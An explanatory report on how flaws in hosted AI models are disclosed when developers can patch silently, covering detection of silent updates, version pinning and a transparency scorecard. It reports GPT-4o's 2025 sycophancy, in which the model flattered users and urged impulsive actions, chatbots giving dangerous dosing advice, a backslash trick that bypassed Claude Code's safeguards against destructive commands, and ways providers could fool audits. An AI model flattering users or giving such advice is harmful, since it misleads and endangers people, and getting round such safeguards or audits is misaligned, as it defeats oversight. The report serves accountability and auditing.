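# Disclosure norms for model flaws when developers can silently patch them

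## How hosted AI models are changed and how their flaws are reported

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about whom to tell about a flaw in a product, in what order and how soon. Norms in software security developed over about thirty years, mostly for programs that people install on their own machines. Many AI products instead use hosted models, which run on a company's servers. People use these models through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, and never hold a copy. The company can therefore change the product for everyone at once, and outsiders may then have no way to access the earlier version.

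### From message to answer

A user's message passes through several components before the reply comes back. Routing software selects which of the company's models handles the request, often sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The chosen model receives the message together with a system prompt, a page or more of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. Retrieval may add passages from a search engine or a database, giving the model material from outside its training. The servers compute the answer piece by piece using the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced. A safety classifier, usually a smaller separate model, screens the message, the answer or both, and can block what it flags.

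The developer of a hosted model controls all changes to it centrally. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes by where they occur. Retraining or compressing the weights alters the model itself, while changes to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing or available tools alter the system around it. Surfaces can also differ, as when the chat app and the API offer the same named model but behave differently. Outsiders see little of this. For instance, no provider in their sample disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

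An episode from 2025 shows how quickly a developer can change a hosted model. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company expected a subtle change and did not announce it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which removed much of the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A researcher who tried to measure the flattery in ChatGPT that Wednesday would have been testing a different model. OpenAI later published a detailed account, but it could have made the fix without publishing one.

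When a vendor patches installed software such as a word processor, old copies survive on disks and in archives, so a sceptic can install one and reproduce the bug. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that most consumer machine-learning products are closed APIs, where users cannot see the version and nobody can reproduce a problem after the repair. They also note that hosted services rarely receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities that alerts users and their security tools.

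By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall a flawed version. Anyone who kept a copy can use it to check claims about the flaw. A corrected release helps only those who switch to it, and a published attack may keep working against everyone else. If a company serves an open-weight model through its own API, though, it can change the prompt, classifiers and routing around the weights.

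### What counts as a flaw

The broadest term is flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Cattell and colleagues give an example: an independent auditor verifies that a model is free of demographic bias, and someone later finds it biased against a group the auditor never examined. Their definition is narrower, covering unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The difference matters because developers usually write the statement of scope, and a developer who has declared medical advice out of scope could argue that bad medical advice is not a flaw. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a procedure for widening the scope to cover common uses that the developer did not foresee.

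A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that an attacker could exploit to cause concrete harm, and for which a specific fix is feasible. This definition follows the August 2026 version of the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Most such vulnerabilities are traditional ones, but the policy also includes a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects.

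The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes a conventional software vulnerability in the web page around the model. Researchers at the security firm Parameter found that a malicious link to a shared conversation could let an attacker read the private chats of anyone who opened it. They told OpenAI on 18 October 2026 through its bug bounty, a programme that pays for such reports. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised it to the most serious category and had a fix in place by 26 October, without changing the model. The vulnerability was made public on 31 October. Parameter reported no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

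Behavioural flaws are harmful or unreliable patterns in what a model says or does, and they can occur without an attacker. The flattery of April 2025 is a clear example, and Transluce also lists manipulation, deception and failures around mental health. The definition refers to patterns because people expect these models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues observe that people learn almost nothing about a spam filter from one misfiled email, but a great deal from a recipe for getting past it. They allow that some outputs are unacceptable even once. Other mistakes have to be weighed together, so Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask that a report on a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

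An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. In May 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old man sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son to combine Xanax, kratom and alcohol and that he died of the resulting overdose. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry on the case, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), classes it as an incident. That classification deserves little weight by itself because it rests on the parents' allegations and an AI system wrote the entry's explanation. A flaw can exist for months without causing an incident, and people may first learn of it when one occurs.

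### Who reports, and to whom

People who report flaws want different things. Independent researchers have no contract with the developer and usually want a fix and the freedom to publish. They run some legal risk, since terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore urge companies to offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

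A litigant needs proof of past harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the parents' complaint alleges ChatGPT "actively recommended" taking Xanax and kratom together on the day their son overdosed. To test that claim, a court would want to know what the system did for one user on that day. A later repair may protect other people, but it cannot show what the system did then, and it may make that harder to find out.

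Auditors examine a system for a client, a regulator or the public, often with access that the developer grants by agreement. They most need a finding that others can check and that is tied to the system named in the audit. The access agreements can limit what auditors may say, and Transluce warns that non-disclosure terms may sometimes prevent it from following its own disclosure policy. The roles also overlap, since a researcher's data can be used as an exhibit in a lawsuit years later, and an auditor may want a flaw fixed as much as anyone else does.

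Everyone who finds a flaw has broadly the same options, which come from software security. In the early years, finders commonly told only the vendor, which left the vendor free to do nothing. In the 1990s, some researchers responded by publishing flaws immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, so that users could defend themselves and vendors would feel some pressure. But attackers read the same lists. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the finder tells the developer first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Cattell and colleagues trace its spread into official rules. Civilian agencies of the US government must have vulnerability disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt a coordinated process.

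Procedures for reporting AI flaws are much less settled. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest 7. Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports and nine allowed for public disclosure. Developers seldom pass a report on to competitors whose models may share the flaw, so a finder who wants to warn them all has to file a separate report with each. Some finders give up on forms and post their jailbreaks on social media. Behavioural flaws are harder to report than security vulnerabilities because many bug bounties cover only security problems.

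Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version and the channel the reporter used to access it. Most of the reporting forms surveyed either ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A report that identifies the model only as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" may be too vague to act on when it arrives. Because these products can change from week to week, it will later be close to useless as a record of which system misbehaved.

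### A chatbot that gives dangerous doses

Suppose a tester with no ties to the developer asks a hosted chatbot the kinds of questions about medicine doses that a patient or parent might ask. The tester runs 200 trials and saves every answer. In 30 of them (15 percent), the chatbot gives advice that could seriously injure someone who followed it. The other 170 answers are acceptable. As far as the tester knows, nobody has been harmed yet.

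The case is invented but plausible. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed as caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes and asked chatbots what to do about a high glucose reading. They counted how often the answers recommended immediate insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose, since overlapping doses can drive blood sugar dangerously low. On basic prompts, the rate ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached through its API, to 98 percent for ChatGPT in its chat app. When the prompt mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, the failure became very rare in all four models tested through APIs. Because the questions were simulated, the study cannot show how often a real parent would get such an answer or act on it.

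In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues also found unstable dosing advice when they asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with impaired kidneys. The recommendations were highly variable and could not be relied on to repeat. A single screenshot of a bad answer is weak evidence about a system like that. The tester's case depends on how many trials produced bad answers, and anyone who doubts that count will want to rerun the trials on the same system.

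This is a behavioural flaw by the definitions above, since it involves no attacker and has not yet caused an incident. The developer could use the system prompt to instruct the model to ask about weight, kidney function and other medicines before it names a dose, or add a classifier that catches dosing questions and refers the user to a pharmacist. Either could be in place within days, while retraining the model would probably take longer. Any of these changes might fix the problem entirely or only for questions worded like the tester's, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

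So the tester has to decide whom to tell first. If the tester tells the developer first, patients may be safer by the end of the week. But after a patch, nobody outside the company could repeat the 200 trials on the system that produced the 30 bad answers unless the company kept the old version available, and the developer could say that the problem was trivial or had never existed. Publishing first would let other researchers check the result while the flaw is live, and would warn patients directly, but many would never see the warning and would keep asking the chatbot about their doses until the developer acted.

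## Silent updates and how outsiders detect them

A patch would cause fewer problems for the tester with 200 saved answers about medicine doses if the developer announced it with a date and a version number. The old system would still be gone, but everyone would know when it was replaced, and other researchers could sort their own results into before and after. Developers announce some changes this way, but outsiders have had to work out their own methods of detecting the rest.

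### What makes an update silent

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects behaviour and the developer has not publicly tied it to a named version and date. Such updates can happen at what they call the model, system and surface layers. At the model layer, a developer may quantize the weights, which means storing them as less precise numbers. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. The system layer includes safety classifiers and settings such as how much computation the model may use for an answer. A developer who tightens a safety classifier without telling anyone has made a silent update, even though the weights are unchanged. Changes at the surface layer include swapping one model for another mid-conversation.

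On this definition a developer can make a silent update by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Anthropic could not announce a change it did not know about, but it later published an account of the bugs. Any measurements of Claude taken during those weeks partly reflect the bugs.

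Whether moving an alias to a new snapshot is silent depends on what the developer publishes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served ten documented releases under the API name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Its release notes announced these updates, but a program using the name would have received no signal that the model had changed. Without such notes, outsiders can only infer a change from the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider can point at updated versions, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

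A model's answers can differ even when the developer hasn't updated it. A model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even without that chance, small differences remain because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. If the dosing chatbot gives a safe answer on Tuesday to a question it got wrong on Monday, the tester has learned very little, because with a failure rate of 15 percent, a safe answer was likely anyway. Twenty safe answers in a row would be stronger evidence of a change, since that would happen only about 4 percent of the time if nothing had changed and every question carried the same 15 percent risk.

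### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer retunes a safety classifier every Friday. Each adjustment changes too few answers to count as material, but after six months the chatbot refuses a whole class of questions that it used to answer. Abraham and Bucknall's definition does not settle this case, because it does not specify how large a material change is or what to measure it against. The last version that the developer publicly described is probably a more useful baseline than the previous week's version, which would let a developer change almost anything gradually without any update counting as material.

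Developers sometimes have good reason to announce an emergency fix only after making it. When OpenAI staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to curb GPT-4o's flattery, stopping to draft a notice would have left users with the harmful version for longer. But urgency is a poor reason for never announcing a fix. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, gives that date and reports that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 percent. A notice three weeks late still lets researchers work out whether their data came from before or after the change, although by then they may no longer be able to test the earlier version.

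OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations is the most awkward of the three cases. In September 2025 the company said in a blog post that ChatGPT would hand some conversations to a different model during "acute distress". According to The Decoder, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said the system covered any conversation that touched on sensitive or emotional topics, and users identified a separate safety variant of GPT-5 that wrote some replies. In his statement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)), Turley said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. Users could not turn the routing off, and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, it was hard to tell when a switch had occurred.

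OpenAI had disclosed the practice in general terms but left users to find out which model had written a given reply. By Abraham and Bucknall's strict test, that is at least partly silent. It also affects evidence, because a transcript labelled "GPT-4o" may contain replies from another model. If the tester wrote some dosing questions as a frightened parent and others as a pharmacist, the two sets might have gone to different models.

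### Why developers keep quiet

Security is the most respectable reason for patching quietly. CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that the firm Backslash Security found more than 30 security fixes in the update logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April and early June 2026. Anthropic had not otherwise publicised them. One fixed a flaw that let a single added backslash bypass the safeguards against commands that erase an entire codebase. Claude Code is a program that customers install, and many wait a week or more before trusting a new version. Attackers could learn from a prominent announcement what to try on those customers in the meantime, but customers who hear nothing do not know that waiting is dangerous.

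This reason is much weaker for a hosted model, where a fix can reach every user at once and leave no old copies to attack. It still applies in part, because a fix may block one wording of a jailbreak but miss similar ones, and the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model. But a developer could announce that a safety classifier changed on 4 May without describing the flaw. Attackers would gain little from that, and they can discover the change anyway by retrying their old prompts.

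Developers also argue that they change these systems constantly and that few people would read a notice about every adjustment. But Claude Code's log listed 16 versions through the first half of June 2026 and was still detailed enough for Backslash to trace each security fix to a version and a date. Too many notices would burden users, but developers could address that by sorting changes by importance. Companies that host other developers' models can also have a financial motive for silence, since they can save money by serving a cheaper version than the one they advertise. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist firm disclosure rules because the rules would add compliance costs, expose them to audits and take away some of the flexibility that silence now gives them.

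### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining those terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such terms with three tests, each with its own consequence.

The capability trigger applies when a change moves scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly alters which of a fixed set of safety questions the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation. The drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed collection of prompts move further than a calibrated limit, whatever the cause. The developer would then have to update the model's documentation. The component trigger applies, without any measurement of behaviour, when the developer changes the system prompt, a classifier, routing, retrieval, tool access or the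 computing budget. The developer would then have to log the change within a set number of days.

These rules handle the hard cases fairly well. The Friday classifier would produce a log entry every week, and the drift trigger would catch the accumulated change if the comparison went back far enough. An emergency fix could go live at once and be logged afterwards. The thresholds still need to be set. Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations, and developers, regulators and researchers would probably argue about them for a long time.

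They also acknowledge that any fixed test is subject to Goodhart's law, meaning that people who have to meet a measure start working on the measure itself. A developer could keep the model's answers steady on the reference prompts while its behavior drifted everywhere else. This could happen without bad faith, since engineers who receive the tester's 200 dosing questions will naturally check their patch against them and may stop when all 200 answers are acceptable. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders hold some that the developer never sees, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

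### Early evidence from GPT-4

Outsiders first tried to detect changes by giving a model the same test at two different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on several tasks. In one task, the models judged whether numbers were prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 percent to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

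The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of capability. Many readers had taken it as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. The first version of the study had tested only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", and neither did the division. A model's capabilities come mostly from its long initial training, which developers do not repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and can bring out a capability or suppress it.

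The revised paper added composites and still found the drop. This apparent contradiction is probably mostly due to the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy for a model to reject. The June result is easier to interpret because that model answered "composite" almost 99 percent of the time, which yields a score of about 50 percent on a balanced set regardless of the model's ability.

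If the dosing chatbot's failure rate drops from 15 percent to zero on the tester's questions, its behaviour on those questions has changed, but it may still produce the same dangerous doses when someone phrases the question differently. The tester also may not have access to both versions of the model. Chen and colleagues did, because OpenAI still offered both as named snapshots, so strictly speaking they were not studying a silent update. Developers who built on ChatGPT complained at the time about changes they could not look up. Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

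### Comparing two batches of answers

A model can change a great deal and keep the same exam score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. The auditor fixes a set of prompts, 25 in the main experiments, and sends each one about ten times. Later, or with another provider, the auditor repeats the process with the same prompts and settings. A two-sample test then assesses whether both batches of answers could have come from the same distribution.

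The test needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

Suppose two March answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two June answers, but a March answer and a June answer match at only 17. The statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If nothing had changed, March and June answers would also match at about 20 positions, and the statistic would be near zero. To judge whether 6 is more than luck, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new batches and recompute the statistic, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 1 in 100 of these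 shuffles give 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In simulations with known alterations such as quantization, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 percent of runs. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so retraining aimed at one subject can leave traces in unrelated answers. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's API) that served Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

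Those 11 failures do not show that anyone changed a model over time, because a host may have served a quantized version from the first day. The audit was possible because Meta had published the weights, which gave the auditors a fixed reference. A closed model like the dosing chatbot has no such reference, and the only substitute is a set of answers collected earlier. A tester who wants to show later that a silent patch occurred has to collect those answers before the developer has any reason to patch the model.

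Detection is also harder when a provider tries to evade it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that if a provider answered only a fifth of requests with a quantized model, this kind of test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Tests can also raise false alarms, because honest providers run the same weights on different hardware and software. In 100 trials with the randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which weights are running. It reduced throughput by less than 3 percent under heavy load, but the provider has to agree to install it.

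Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a text-only test that kept false alarms at or below 6.9 percent on 26 honest endpoints. When one request in ten was substituted, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the two-sample idea to the tools an AI agent chooses, which may suit systems that fail more through their actions than through their text.

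### Cheaper alarms

Running Gao and colleagues' test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that cuts this to 14 cents. A model assigns a probability to every candidate token before picking one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records these logarithms. They vary between requests around a stable average, so a shift in the average suggests that something has changed. On small models whose weights the researchers had deliberately altered, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

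Researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's API, though the threshold was deliberately strict and the result doesn't apply to the ChatGPT app. Most of the 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

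Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method that doesn't need them. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. At the minimum temperature, a model picks the highest-ranked token, so even a tiny change in the weights can change the output an auditor sees when two tokens are tied, while a small change has no visible effect when one token leads clearly. In the paper's mathematical analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for a clear leader and grows without limit for a tie.

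Prompts that draw more than one answer from the same model are common. To find them, the auditor sends short random inputs three times each, keeps a few whose answers vary, and samples those 50 times each to establish which answers occur. After that, three samples of each are enough for a routine check. If the model used to alternate between two tokens and now gives only one, it has probably changed. Over 23 days, the method flagged lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model about twice the size.

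An alarm of this kind does not distinguish a new model from a new server configuration. It can also miss the patch the tester expects. If the developer adds a classifier that acts only on questions about medicine doses, the model's reply to "x" will stay the same. The tester would have to keep sampling dosing questions as well, which would cost more and might break the developer's rules. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

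### A feed that changed during a study

Researchers who have a company's cooperation can miss a change too. In autumn 2020, Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to give some randomly chosen users a chronological feed and compare them with users who kept the normal algorithmic feed. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed, which many readers took as good news about the algorithm.

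Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the normal feed during the experiment. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the US presidential election, and the *Science* article did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the study. Emergency measures that Meta later withdrew may therefore account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit. The estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not line up exactly.

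Meta had not entirely hidden the measures. According to Courthouse News, the company told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about them. The study's independent rapporteur said that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the system they were studying.

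Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could alter its feed to influence a study if it knew that researchers were watching, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so in this case. An AI developer gains that knowledge from a private report, which identifies the behaviour being measured and often includes the prompts used.

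## Version pinning and what it can reproduce

Many developers offer their models under two kinds of name. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a stable product name that the developer can point at different versions over time. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, identifies one version that is meant to stay the same. Researchers who worry that a hosted model will change during a study can pin the version, which means requesting the snapshot instead of the alias.

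### Two requests to GPT-4o

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, compares a line of code that requests gpt-4o with an otherwise identical one that requests gpt-4o-2024-11-20. It classes the use of the undated alias as a defect because the program's behaviour may change even if nobody edits its code.

Suppose two testers began sending the same dosing questions to GPT-4o in June 2024, one using the alias and the other using gpt-4o-2024-05-13, then the only dated version. Both would have reached the same model. OpenAI later released snapshots dated August and November, and moved the alias to the August one. After that move, the tester using the alias would have received answers from a different model without any error message. The other tester could have kept using the May version until 23 October 2026, the shutdown date in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.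 Requests for it would then have failed, so the tester would have noticed the change.

An API's reply often includes a field naming the snapshot that produced it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication study, used this field to confirm that the alias gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, the version used in the original study. Testers should save the field with every answer, because an alias's history can be hard to reconstruct. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when gpt-4o had begun pointing to the August snapshot, and another user shared their own list of aliases and the snapshots they pointed to.

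Users can't tell from a model's name alone whether it is a pin, so they have to check the documentation. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has used identifiers without dates for fixed snapshots, according to Abraham and Bucknall. By contrast, DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through the ten releases mentioned earlier. In one of them, DeepSeek V2.5, it also redirected deepseek-coder to the same model as deepseek-chat.

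### What can change around a pinned model

When a developer offers a pinned version, it promises only to keep the model's weights the same. The developer or host can still change the rest of the system, and the same snapshot may behave differently on different services. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so OpenAI's API might answer a dosing question that Azure refuses. A developer could also add a similar filter to its own API without changing the snapshot's name.

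Hidden instructions can change in the same way. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of the model behind ChatGPT. They were content to let OpenAI keep its system prompt secret as long as the snapshot's behaviour stayed fixed. This seems a reasonable compromise, since researchers replicating a study need the model to have the same instructions but do not need to know what they are.

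Numerical precision is another variable. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format that uses about four bits per number, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Hardware and serving software matter too. A pin would probably not have protected researchers from Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs, because those bugs left the weights unchanged. Routing can also override a pin. According to Groq's documentation, requests for some older Llama models automatically go to newer ones.

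### Why temperature zero is not a pin

Researchers sometimes set the temperature to zero or supply a fixed seed and assume that this makes an experiment repeatable. These settings control only how tokens are sampled, so results can still change if the developer changes the model.

Suppose that in March a chatbot about to name a dose assigns 52 percent probability to "5 ml" and 48 percent to "10 ml". At temperature zero it picks the likelier option, so it always recommends 5 ml. In June an update shifts the probabilities to 47 and 53 percent, and the chatbot now always recommends 10 ml. Sampling with a fixed seed would not necessarily prevent this change. The seed fixes the random number used for the choice, and the chatbot picks "5 ml" if that number is below the probability of "5 ml". If the number is 0.50, the chatbot recommends 5 ml in March, when that probability is 0.52, and 10 ml in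 June, when it is 0.47.

Even an unchanged model's answers vary, sometimes a great deal. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. Every run identified the same items in only 28 percent of model-prompt pairs.

Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting. The API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes it, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The tester with the dosing questions loses little, because they want to know how often a dangerous answer appears among the range that patients receive. At temperature zero, each question would tend to get the same answer every time.

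### Repeating, checking and proving

Researchers, auditors and litigants want different things from a pinned version, and it works best for researchers who want to repeat an experiment. If the dosing chatbot is available as a snapshot and its true failure rate is 15 percent, a second researcher who reruns the 200 trials should usually get between 20 and 40 bad answers. A count of three would be far too low to be due to chance, and would suggest that the system around the weights had changed.

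Version pinning works only while the snapshot remains available. Four of the eight models Sarkar measured disappeared from the commercial service within ten weeks. Because their weights were public, someone could still run them elsewhere, though not on the same system. Sarkar had also tried a large DeepSeek model, which returned no usable answer in 27 logged attempts. He later suspected that his software had stopped waiting too soon, but by then the service had retired the model, so he could not check. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that research on closed models, which outsiders cannot run elsewhere, expires when the models are retired.

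Careful records help when a model version can't be pinned. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, lists each model's API identifier and the dates of data collection. The team plans to check whether each provider's terms allow it to share the raw answers. If they don't, the team will supply scripts for others to generate their own, but a later model may give different answers.

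An auditor who wants to check a developer's safety report needs a chain of custody, a record linking the model in the report to the model that customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety report published with the model) gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall could not determine from the card which dated snapshot produced the results. An auditor who gets a worse score than the card reports therefore cannot tell whether the card was wrong or described a different system.

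Anthropic comes closer. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but an outsider cannot reproduce those scores with the public model.

Pinning is least useful for proving past behaviour. The parents who sued OpenAI over their son's overdose need to show what ChatGPT told him on a particular day, but chat apps do not disclose which snapshot wrote an answer. Even if the parents found the right snapshot, today's classifiers would screen its replies. If it still recommended the same combination of drugs, that would support their account, but a refusal could come from a classifier that OpenAI added later. Likewise, a successful rerun by the tester would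 be good evidence of the flaw, but a failed one would not disprove the original finding of 30 bad answers.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how far developers' public information supports such checks. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four additional questions apply to seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. The main results for the nine providers follow.

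| Property | Providers |
|---|---|
| API names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias reaches | 2 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a pinned snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
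| A way to match an API answer to the evaluated system | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Disclosure of the snapshot behind the chat app | 0 of 7 with an app |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because it has no comparable chat app and two questions did not apply to it. Among the hosts, six met three of the four criteria and Fireworks AI met two.

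One person did the scoring, so the totals depend partly on that person's judgement. Each score has a supporting quotation, a link and an access date. A co-author audited whether this evidence justified the scores, which is a weaker check than having two people score independently. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers, out of nine, whose release notes describe changes in a model's behaviour. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, which limited what the rater could confirm.

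The zeros are more reliable than the rankings because a single counterexample would overturn each zero, and Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for one. The zeros do not mean that developers neglect safety testing, since most publish substantial results. They also do not show that any developer serves a different model from the one it names. The version named in an API's reply is the developer's own statement, which outsiders cannot check. Lying seems a smaller worry than an honest discrepancy, such as a classifier that changed after the evaluation.

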